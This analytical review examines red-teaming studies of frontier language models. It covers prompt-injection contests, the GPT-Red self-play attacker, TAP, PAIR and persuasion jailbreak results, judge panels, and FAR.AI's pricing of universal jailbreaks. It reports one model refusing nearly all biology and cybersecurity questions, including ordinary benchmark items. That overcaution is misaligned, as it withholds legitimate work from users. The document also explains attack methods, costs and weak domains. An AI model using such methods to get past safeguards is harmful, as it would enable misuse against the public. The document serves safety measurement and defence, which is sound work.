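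A comparison with individuals is fairer. Three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 percent, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two contestants. The search's results also vary a lot between runs. If a second run had broken three of the nine scenarios the first missed, the search would have reached 79 percent and beaten the best contestant. But people put more effort into some scenarios than others, while the search treated them all alike, so the best contestant might have done better with equal effort on each.

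An average over all submissions would be an even worse measure of human ability, because it includes beginners and people who submit the same text again and again. The contest shows how misleading it can be. Contestants faced the same scenario with and without a defence, and didn't know whether a defence was present:

| Defence and model | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|
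| Protect AI, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 12.8% | 32.5% |
| PromptGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| Spotlighting, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.8% | 43.7% |
| MELON, Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning | 11.1% | 0.4% |

A filter that only blocks text can't make an injection work better, so the higher success rates with Protect AI and PromptGuard must come from differences in who attempted each challenge and how often they submitted. The scoring may have contributed, since a contestant with a working injection had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of it. The lower success rate with MELON is more convincing because it appeared on five of the six models tested, though 69 submissions still got past the defence.

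For GPT-5, the success rate against Protect AI rounded to 0.0 percent, but the researchers report that contestants beat every challenge. Either fewer than one submission in 2,000 succeeded or the two results are based on different standards. The contest required the assistant to complete both the user's task and the attacker's, while the automated tests counted only the attacker's.

A later contest suggests that people don't quickly run out of attacks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed the Gray Swan competition in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model. The participants' 8,648 successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate as the number of attempts grew. A few skilled participants accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes. If the same holds elsewhere, the result of a human test depends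 heavily on how long it runs and on whether a few particular people take part.

### Attackers trained by the laboratories

In late 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI gave different accounts of whether human attackers were still better than automated ones. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at discovering creative attacks. In December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a model trained by reinforcement learning to attack the agent in the Atlas browser. The model had found strategies missing from both the company's human red-teaming and outside reports. In one case, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and a planted email made it send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

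Unlike an outsider, this attacker could try an injection on a simulated copy of the agent and read the agent's full reasoning before trying again. OpenAI used the attacker's discoveries to train a more resistant agent, but gave no success rates. The account therefore shows that a trained attacker can find attacks that people miss, but not how often.

OpenAI published measurements in July 2026 in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attacker model trained with about as much computing power as some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) points out that most academic attackers train against a fixed defender. GPT-Red trained by self-play, in which the attacker and several defender models improve together. The attacker earns a reward for a valid attack that succeeds, and a defender earns one for resisting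 the attack while finishing its original task. Without the task requirement, a defender could win by refusing to do anything.

Having several defenders also kept the attacker from relying on one trick. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With several defenders of different strengths, it had to look for each one's weaknesses, and attacks that worked on one model didn't always work on the others.

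OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, compared with 13 percent for humans. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. This seems to reverse Nasr and colleagues' result, where people succeeded in every scenario and the search in 69 percent.

The two comparisons probably count human success differently. Wallace and colleagues describe their measure as an average attack success rate, and they found that an ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to submit a single attack without testing it first. That would be surprising if the human figure counted a scenario as a success whenever any of several hundred people succeeded. It makes more sense if 13 percent is the success rate of a typical human attack. GPT-Red is clearly a strong attacker, but it could test its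 attacks on the target before submitting one, and the figures don't show that it would beat the whole group of people or the best person in it. Wallace and colleagues also say that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

The comparison with untrained models is more useful, because they had the same tools. Access to the target considerably improved GPT-5.5's attacks, and training improved them further. In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red broke harder ones too. In a live trial, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and then attacked the real one. It achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

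OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to train its own models. Nasr and colleagues had argued that training on a fixed set of attacks gives little protection, and that in image research, adversarial training produced real robustness only when it generated new attacks during training. GPT-Red applies this principle on a much larger scale. After OpenAI included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6, their success rate in the competition scenarios fell below 4 percent. When Wallace and colleagues reran the human attacks from the 2025 competition on GPT-5.6, none of them worked.

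But newer human attacks did work. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results for 1,130 attacks that people wrote in a later round of the same competition, with new scenarios. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 20.0 percent chance of success against the strongest version of GPT-5.6, almost the same as the 20.8 percent against GPT-5.5, and a 2.0 percent chance against Claude Opus 5. Anthropic is a competitor and ran the test itself, but it had no obvious reason to favour GPT-5.5 over GPT-5.6. The most likely explanation is that training against GPT-Red protected GPT-5.6 much better from attacks like GPT-Red's, and from older human attacks, than from new human ones.

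Repeated attacks may be part of the problem. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports that training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times. *PIPETTE* (2026) notes that recent training methods discourage repetition by rewarding differences in wording. An attacker can express one idea in thousands of ways, so different wording doesn't guarantee different ideas.

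Demand for human attackers has continued. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the Gray Swan competition between late 2025 and August 2026, with support from government institutes and the major developers. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, October 2026) reported that a new version would offer $300,000 in prizes, fifteen times the prize money of the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran.

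Some tests now combine people with automated methods. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that attacks using search, reinforcement learning and human insight. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With Opus 5's reasoning mode on, 0.56 percent of attempts succeeded, and 13 scenarios had at least one success. Against the older Claude Opus 4.8, 7.03 percent of attempts succeeded, across 23 scenarios. A filter that inspects incoming material for injections reduced Opus 5's figures to 0.18 percent and 4 scenarios.

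The successes all came from 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same 0.56 percent chance of succeeding, about 27 scenarios would have had at least one success. In a similar test where Claude operated a computer through its screen, all of the roughly 15 successes against Opus 5 came from one of the 14 scenarios.

The coding test was only partly adaptive. Shade's attackers had practised on the same 40 scenarios, but against earlier models, and Anthropic then used those attackers on the new models. The low success rate on Opus 5 therefore measures how well the attacks transfer, and an attacker that practised on Opus 5 itself might do better.

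## Tree search against Claude models in 2026

The original test of TAP used 50 forbidden requests. In 2026, researchers at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) ran TAP on 7,826 harmful requests against recent Claude models from Anthropic. The first version of *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reported results for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. It came out on June 15, according to AI4I's *Jailbreaks and Frontier Models* (2026). The current version adds Fable 5.1 and applies a stricter rule for what counts as a success.

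All three models are still available, but Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also lists Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which followed Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.2, which followed Fable 5.1.

### Four attacks on one list of requests

The researchers queried the models through an online service and saw only the text they returned. Their attacker was an open Qwen model modified not to refuse to write attacks. They ran TAP with b = 3, w = 4 and D = 3, which allowed at most 24 queries per request. They ran PAIR with eight streams of up to twelve rounds each, or up to 96 queries.

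The other two attacks use no feedback. In one-shot persuasion, the attacker model rewrites the request once, using a human persuasion technique. The fixed disguises are six mechanical changes to the request, such as encoding its text. The table shows the share of attempts that a panel of judge models confirmed as successful.

| Attack | Attempts per model | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
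| TAP | 7,826 | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 7,826 | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR (partial) | 4,346 and 3,766 | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not run |
| Fixed disguises | 46,956 | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 against both attacks run on all three models, so a newer version isn't necessarily harder to attack. The PAIR row is only a rough guide because it covers 38 of the list's 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and only 27 for Fable 5, where a software bug stopped the run. The researchers gave up on PAIR against Fable 5.1 after running out of credit.

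The fixed disguises were slightly more effective than the table suggests. Each request went through all six disguises, so they had six attempts per request where TAP had one. If the 80 successes against Opus 4.8 were all on different requests, the disguises worked on about 1 percent of requests, still far below TAP's 8.52 percent.

Other fixed attacks did work on these models. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that the security company 0DIN tested its catalogue of known jailbreaks and found that 91 worked on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because 0DIN lost access to the model before it finished testing. These jailbreak counts can't be compared directly with success rates on requests, but they show that the AI4I result applies to the six disguises tested, not to every attack written in advance.

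### Early success and larger budgets

TAP found just over half of its successes in the first step, with 247 of 477 against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. By the third step, few new ones appeared. These totals differ from the final counts of 393 and 685. The 477 is the June count, from before the stricter judging.

TAP's first step uses at most 3 of the 24 queries, and on Fable 5 it succeeded on 3.2 percent of the requests. The second and third steps, with up to 21 queries in total, succeeded on 3.0 percent of the remaining requests. The first step's success rate per allowed query was about seven times as high.

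The attacker model also has no replies to learn from in the first step. More than half of TAP's successes against the two Fable models therefore came without feedback, from rewriting the request in up to three ways and sending each version. Franco attributes most of the remaining vulnerability to adaptive attacks that rewrite prompts in response to refusals, but based on these counts, the first rewrite seems to matter more than rewriting after a refusal.

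Franco concludes that deeper searches bring diminishing returns. That is a fair reading of the three steps the researchers ran, but it is weak evidence about much larger query budgets. Whenever some requests are easier to break than others, a search's yield falls after the first step because the easy ones break first. Suppose 3 percent of requests break within three queries and another 30 percent would each need about 200. A search limited to 24 queries would seem to level off, even though a longer one would break eleven times as many requests.

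PAIR could use four times as many queries as TAP on Opus 4.8, so comparing their results gives a rough check on whether more queries help. In the five categories where the two attacks covered nearly the same requests, PAIR succeeded 297 times and TAP 350 times. PAIR did much better on cybersecurity, with 134 successes to TAP's 83, and much worse on crime and economic harm, with 47 to TAP's 117. More queries evidently don't guarantee more successes when the attack methods differ. A tester with queries to spare might do better to run both searches than to extend either one.

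Repeating a search may also help, as it did for Chao and colleagues with PAIR. The AI4I researchers ran each search once per request, so their results don't show how many more requests would have succeeded on a second run.

One-shot persuasion has the smallest budget of all, and against Fable 5.1 it came close to matching TAP. The study gives no costs in dollars, but list prices allow an estimate. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives the same price for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If a query has 500 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens, including the model's reasoning, then

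cost per query = (500 × $10 + 1,500 × $50) / 1,000,000 = $0.08

A full TAP search of 24 queries would cost $1.92. Dividing by the success rates gives the cost of one confirmed success:

| Attack | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot persuasion | $19 | $1.05 |
| TAP, if every search used 24 queries | $38 | $22 |

The TAP figures are upper limits under these assumptions, because searches stop at the first apparent success and delete off-topic prompts. All four figures leave out the cost of the attacker model, the judges and labour. Even so, they show that it can cost little to jailbreak a model on a single request, and that the cheapest method depends on the model. At 96 queries per request, running PAIR on the whole list could have cost up to $60,000, which helps explain why that run was abandoned.

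### Refusing to answer and resisting when answering

Across TAP and one-shot persuasion, Opus 4.8 returned some text in 91.0 percent of attempts, Fable 5.1 in 76.4 percent and Fable 5 in 56.1 percent. An empty reply can't contain anything harmful, so frequent empty replies lower a model's attack success rate regardless of how it behaves when it does reply.

To separate the two effects, the researchers recalculated the success rates using only attempts that drew a reply. The relationship is simple:

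**success rate = share of attempts answered × success rate among answered attempts**

"Answered" here means any text, including a written refusal. Dividing the original rates by the recalculated ones gives the share answered under each attack:

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP: share answered | 84% | 52% | 72% |
| TAP: success when answered | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion: share answered | 98% | 61% | 80% |
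| Persuasion: success when answered | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under TAP disappears after adjusting for how many attempts it answered. If Fable 5 had answered 84 percent of attempts and given harmful answers at the same rate as on those it did answer, TAP's success rate would have been 8.2 percent, close to the 8.52 percent on Opus 4.8. The same adjustment accounts for a little over half of the rise in TAP's success rate from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Under persuasion, by contrast, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers almost 14 times as often as Fable 5, counting only the attempts each model answered.

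Safety filters are a likely source of the empty replies. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that if a classifier blocks a request before the model has produced any output, the customer receives a normal response with no content. It lists Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 among the models with such classifiers, but not Opus 4.8. A blocked request goes to another model only if the customer has set that up, according to Anthropic's help pages. But the AI4I study doesn't identify the cause, and such filters can't easily explain why Opus 4.8 also returned nothing in 9 percent of attempts.

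The results on cybersecurity fit this explanation. TAP succeeded on 11.4 percent of cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, 0.6 percent of those to Fable 5 and 1.1 percent of those to Fable 5.1. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, including those in ordinary capability tests. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one counting each refusal as a failure and one including answers from a substitute model.

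Filters may also explain why Fable 5.1 answered more often. Anthropic states in its report on the model that it adjusted the safeguards to block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch. Such a change makes a model more useful, but it also lets more attacks through.

The recalculated rates are hard to compare because each covers a different set of prompts. A filter presumably blocks the most obviously dangerous prompts, so the half that Fable 5 answered was probably not random and may have been milder than the prompts Opus 4.8 answered. If so, the two models' similar rates don't show that they are equally resistant. A better comparison would use only prompts that all three models answered. That is possible for one-shot persuasion if the models receive identical prompts, but much harder for TAP, which writes different prompts for each target.

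The original rates are still the relevant ones for deciding whether to deploy a model, because a blocked attack has failed whatever blocked it. The recalculated rates, which count only answered prompts, help predict what would happen if the filter changed. The results suggest that if Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's filter, TAP would succeed more often, while one-shot persuasion would still rarely work.

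### Five judges and the number of successes

A TAP search has to score every reply, so the researchers used one fast model as a scorer during the attacks. A panel of five models from five vendors then checked each reply that the scorer had flagged as a success. An attempt counted only if at least four of the five classified the reply as harmful. The panel rejected 6 to 84 percent of the flagged replies, depending on the attack and the target. A study that relied on the scorer alone could have reported up to about six times as many successes as the panel confirmed.

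The judges disagreed widely. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0 percent of the flagged attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5 percent. With the same attacks and replies, using GPT-6 Astra Pro as the only judge would have given more than three times as many successes as using Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Requiring agreement among judges reduces the influence of any single one. Suppose each judge labels 30 percent of harmless replies and 80 percent of harmful ones as harmful, and the judges' errors are independent. If an attack counts as a success when two of three judges label the reply harmful, 22 percent of harmless replies and 90 percent of harmful ones count. Requiring four of five lowers those figures to 3 percent and 74 percent, which removes most of the false successes but also some real ones. Real judges tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the benefit is smaller in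 practice.

The June version used the weaker rule, which required two of three judges to agree. One of those judges confirmed 99 to 100 percent of the replies it read, so a reply almost always needed only one vote from the other two. In the example above, adding a judge who always agrees to two ordinary ones would wrongly confirm 51 percent of harmless replies.

In June, Franco reported 1,620 successes against Opus 4.8 and 702 against Fable 5 across all four attacks. Judging the attacks again lowered these totals to the current 1,315 and 620. It also lowered TAP's success rate from 11.51 to 8.52 percent on Opus 4.8 and from 6.10 to 5.02 percent on Fable 5. These declines don't mean that either model improved.

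Both the judges and the rule changed after June, but the results under other rules help to separate the two. This table combines TAP and one-shot persuasion:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 (June panel) | 7.59% | 3.32% | Not tested |
| 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
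| 5 of 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

If a simple majority had been enough, the new panel would have confirmed more successes than the June panel did. The published rates therefore fell because a fourth vote was required, not because the judges were stricter. One count, for PAIR against Fable 5, rose from 162 to 177 under the new system, presumably because the new judges accepted some replies that the old ones had rejected.

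Fable 5 has the lowest attack success rate under every voting rule, but the order of the other two models depends on the rule. Opus 4.8 is the most vulnerable if one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 is if three or more are needed. Successful attacks on Fable 5.1 seem to be more clear-cut, since its rate drops by only 17 percent between the one-vote and four-vote rules, compared with 45 percent for Opus 4.8. This could partly reflect a change in method, because the attacker model also acted as the scorer in the TAP run against Fable 5.1 and may have flagged fewer borderline replies.

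A panel can't correct every error the scorer makes. It never sees a harmful reply that the scorer missed. A false alarm also ends the search early, as Mehrotra and colleagues found with a weak evaluator. If the panel then rejects that reply, the attempt counts as a failure, although a longer search might have succeeded. The confirmed rates therefore probably understate what these searches could have achieved with a better scorer.

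No one has checked a large sample of the verdicts by hand. In a small sample of unanimous verdicts on Fable 5.1, about a fifth of the replies opened with what looked like a refusal, a warning or an educational note. The researchers read these in full and found that most went on to supply what the attacker had asked for, so judging those replies by their openings alone would give the wrong verdict.

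### Comparing Fable 5 with Fable 5.1

The researchers attacked the first two models with a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, but used a newer model, a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8, against Fable 5.1. A better attacker may therefore explain some of the apparent decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

The study gives three reasons to think that the attacker doesn't fully explain the results. The two Qwen models are similar in size and origin. A stronger attacker should also raise the success rate of every attack by a similar factor, but persuasion became 18 times as successful while TAP became less than twice as successful. Finally, a stronger attacker shouldn't make a target look safer, yet TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2 to 5.5 percent.

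The last reason is the strongest, because it suggests that Fable 5.1 really did change. The other two are weaker because an attacker's size was a poor guide to its success in Morasso and colleagues' tests of TAP, and because there is no reason to expect the same improvement in both attacks. TAP gives a weak attacker several tries and some feedback, while one-shot persuasion depends entirely on a single prompt, so a better writer could help it far more. The study treats the direction of the change as more reliable than its size. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but the study did not include that test.

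### What counts as harm

The requests include ransomware and child exploitation, but also insults, misuse of brands, and medical, legal and financial advice. The category that contains advice and psychological manipulation makes up about a fifth of the requests and accounted for a quarter of TAP's successes against Fable 5.1. The overall success rate of 8.75 percent is therefore not the rate at which TAP obtained help with serious crimes.

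The models also had different weaknesses. With TAP and persuasion combined, Opus 4.8 did worst on phishing and ransomware, where 26.7 percent of attempts succeeded. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, at 45.6 percent, and Fable 5 was the weakest of the three on misinformation, at 21.7 percent. The subcategories range from 28 to 599 requests, so a different mix of requests could change the overall rates and perhaps the ranking.

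Franco argues that with millions of interactions a day, success rates of this size would produce a steady stream of harmful output. The comparison is loose because the rates come from deliberate attacks using harmful requests, while most interactions involve neither. The tests also left out the added instructions, output filters and monitoring of a finished product. The argument is stronger for a single determined attacker, who can try many requests at little cost and needs only some of them to work.

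Each success also covers only one request. FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks of Fable 5 and found none below an estimated $14,000, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). This is compatible with TAP's results, since an attack can work on one request in twenty without working on nearly all of them.

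## The price of a universal jailbreak on four frontier models

Someone planning serious harm has many questions, and a single jailbreak that worked for most of them would save a lot of work. In July 2026, FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard, which ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find such a jailbreak. The first edition covers Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI), Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google), Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) and GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI).

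### What counts as universal

Timm and colleagues assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75 percent (54) of the requests in any one domain, even if it fails in the others.

A response counts as a success only if the model complies, stays on the subject and supplies at least half of the harmful details on a checklist written for that request. The test doesn't check whether those details are correct. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, cites one group's finding that jailbreaking could cut a model's accuracy by up to 92 percent, but also newer work that found almost no loss in recent frontier models. Gleave advises against relying on jailbroken models being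 wrong.

The automatic judge rarely gave false positives, but across all domains it missed 24 percent of the successes that human reviewers confirmed. In biology it missed about a third. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would score only 48, below the 75 percent needed to pass. The miss rate is probably lower for the detailed answers that a strong jailbreak produces, and ten jailbreaks did pass the biology test on the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding no passing jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cyber, where the judge missed only 11 percent.

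### Random and expert-guided combinations

FAR.AI collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can form more than 100 million valid combinations. It tested 1,000 combinations drawn at random and another 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. The attacks were static, because neither method used a model's replies to write the next one. The search consisted only of proposing, scoring and selecting attacks.

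Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers screened them in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. Each combination faces eight requests and advances if it succeeds on at least four.
2. The survivors face 24 new requests and must succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining combinations face all 72 requests and must succeed on at least 54.

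The first stage rarely discards a good attack. A combination that works on exactly 75 percent of requests has about a 97 percent chance of passing it.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of one by random search | $58 | $278 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |

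The expert's combinations worked much more often than random ones on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77 percent of them were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6 percent of random combinations. On Gemini, the shares were 46 and 2 percent. The expert had not tailored the combinations to either model. Someone with the same experience could expect to break Grok with the first or second combination they tried, so the price of a random search is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker would pay.

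The expert mostly exploited weaknesses that random search had also found. Across the ten pairings of these two models and five domains, the two methods' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Random search therefore seems good enough to show where a model is weak, though it greatly understates the severity.

Neither method found a universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models. Grok and Gemini block most biology requests before the model starts to answer. With no jailbreak applied, these blocks stopped at least 97 percent of biology requests to Gemini and at least 80 percent of those to Grok, but none of the cyber requests to either. Google and SpaceXAI can evidently build such a filter but had not extended it to every domain. Gleave's explanation is that developers started with biology, and that harmful requests are easier to tell from legitimate ones there than in chemistry.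 Davies similarly reported that testers at the UK AI Security Institute took five hours to find a biological jailbreak, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content.

Filters that block requests in advance explain only part of the resistance. When FAR.AI sent requests without a jailbreak, Fable 5's safeguards blocked every one in all five domains. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked at most 3 percent of chemical requests and 11 percent of explosives requests, yet no combination was universal in those domains either. Its resistance there must come mainly from the model's training or from later checks.

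Newer versions were not always more resistant. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology, where Grok 4.3 had ten, but it had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains. FAR.AI also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and found none on either. The judge is unlikely to have produced the zeros on Claude and GPT models by missing successful jailbreaks. Human reviewers checked 200 randomly chosen attempts on GPT-5.5 and the older Claude Opus 4.7 and confirmed no successful jailbreaks.

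### What the price includes

The headline price is a simple average:

**average cost = money spent on the search / universal jailbreaks found**

FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on random combinations for Grok (63 successes × $58 each) and $5,000 for Gemini (18 × $278). The Gemini average is less precise because it is based on so few successes. Given chance alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about $180 to $440, compared with about $46 to $74 for Grok.

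These figures are based on the token prices customers pay, so they depend on the developer's price list as well as its safeguards. Wheatley (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI's newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI* that Grok 4.5 launched at far lower prices than its competitors. But most of the gap between Grok and Gemini comes from their safeguards. Gemini's figure is 4.8 times Grok's because FAR.AI found 3.5 times fewer jailbreaks for Gemini and spent 1.4 times as much on the search.

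The price applies only if the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools and the developer doesn't stop the search. It also excludes the expert's time, so there is no comparable dollar figure for the expert-guided jailbreaks. The first stage alone takes 40,000 attempts per model for the random combinations, or about 630 for each universal jailbreak found on Grok, which gives a developer that monitors accounts many chances to notice the harmful traffic. Gleave considers account bans a weak obstacle for now because resellers offer cheap replacements, and suggests requiring a minimum deposit to make each new account cost something.

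Timm and colleagues also calculated a more elaborate price. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten small variations on one idea are worth less than ten different ideas. They therefore modelled an attacker who works through the combinations in random order, tries each on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about a hundred and stops at the first that proves universal:

**modelled cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before a success × correction for near-duplicates**

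| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Above $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Above $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |

Both methods show that Grok is cheaper to break than Gemini, and that ranking held under every change of settings the researchers tried. Their results differ on which domains are weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's launch statement, names cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak found. In the modelled costs, however, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where Grok failed. The simple average counts every variation as a separate find, while the cost model discounts near-duplicates and jailbreaks that only just qualify, so cyber probably had many finds of one or both kinds.

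In the technical report, $58 is the price of a Grok jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and no combination was universal in biology. The report therefore doesn't support the launch statement's further claim that $58 was enough for an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok in every domain.

### What finding nothing can show

An average cost can't be calculated when the number of jailbreaks is zero, but an unsuccessful search still gives some information. Suppose that each dollar spent has the same small chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and that the average cost of finding one is C. The chance of spending S dollars and finding nothing is then

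P(nothing found) = e^(−S/C)

This chance falls to 5 percent when S/C reaches the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. If C were less than a third of S, a search this long would come up empty less than 5 percent of the time. At 95 percent confidence, therefore,

**average cost > S / 3**

If a tester spends $3,000 without finding a universal jailbreak, that supports a lower bound of $1,000 on its price. To support a bound of $14,200, the tester would have to spend about $42,500 without finding one.

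FAR.AI didn't calculate its bound from its actual spending in this way. Its table of modelled costs puts Grok's price in biology above $14,200, but the whole random search on Grok, in all five domains, cost about $3,700. Even if all of that money had gone to biology, dividing by 3 would give a bound of only about $1,200.

The published bound comes from the modelled cost instead. When no combination succeeds, the formula would divide by zero, so the researchers replace the zero with 3. The bound is then one third of the modelled cost of testing all the combinations. For a single domain, a bound of $14,200 corresponds to a modelled cost of about $42,500.

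That bill is hard to reconcile with the modeled attacker's behavior. If nearly every combination fails the first screen, the attacker makes only about eight attempts with each, or 8,000 for the random combinations. To reach that bill, each attempt would have to cost more than $5. At Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, each would use more than 100,000 tokens, close to the maximum that FAR.AI allowed.

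The $14,200 bound makes more sense if the attacker gives every combination the full test of 103 attempts, which works out to about 41 cents per attempt. Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who does this without screening first, and the bound is the same. Yet screening should make a fruitless search about 13 times cheaper, which would lower the bound to about $1,100. The bound is also the same for all four models, although the formula uses each model's own token prices, so it looks like a common ceiling rather than a measurement of each model.

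An estimate from plausible spending gives a similar result. At 8 cents per attempt, the rate assumed earlier for TAP on Fable 5, the first stage of the random search would have cost $3,200. Dividing by 3 gives about $1,070 for a universal jailbreak in any of the five domains. The real price could be far higher, but this search was too small to show that.

The claim that prices vary "more than a hundredfold" is weaker for the same reason. It compares a simple average of $58 with a bound from the modelled cost. With a bound of $1,070, Fable 5 would be at least 18 times as expensive to jailbreak as Grok and about four times as expensive as Gemini.

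The plain counts are better evidence of a large gap. The reasoning behind S/3 also applies to the number of combinations. None of the 500 expert-guided combinations succeeded on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the true success rate on each is probably below 3/500, or 0.6 percent. Grok's rate was 77 percent, or 385 successes, and Gemini's was 46 percent. By that measure, universal jailbreaks were at least 128 times rarer on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol than on Grok, and at least 77 times rarer than on Gemini. The combinations share building blocks and tend to fail together, so 500 of them provide less evidence than 500 unrelated attacks, but the difference in counts is still large.

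All of these bounds depend on the success rate staying constant. That is a reasonable assumption for random combinations, because later attempts don't use the results of earlier ones, but a bad one for an attacker who learns. A tester who had stopped Nasr and colleagues' attack on Data Sentinel before its sudden improvement and divided the bill by 3 would have greatly overestimated the price of breaking the defence.

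Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks because running them on every request and model would have been too expensive, though they acknowledge these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The leaderboard is therefore least informative about the two models for which it lists no universal jailbreaks. According to The Cognitive Revolution, breaking OpenAI's and Anthropic's models takes a determined expert weeks. That suggests their safeguards are strong, but also that people do find universal jailbreaks for them.

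### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the leaderboard alongside its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under the standard, developers should deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that attackers cannot reliably use any known or easily found version of the listed attacks to get operational help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

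The standard is based on what competitors already do. Every attack on the list belongs to a known class, and at least some developers already use defences against it in their products, so a developer that fails can't claim that the problem is unsolved. The researchers recommend using input and output filters, monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal activations, and training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions, all together. They also advise testing attacks in combination, because a model that resists each one separately may still fail when an attacker combines them.

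Gleave ranks monitoring of the model's reasoning first among these. A jailbroken model usually still writes about the harmful action it is going to take, which a monitor can detect. Gleave also warns that monitors of internal activations can fail together with the model's own refusals, because both depend on the same activations. This qualifies the report's expectation that such monitors will be harder to bypass than text filters.

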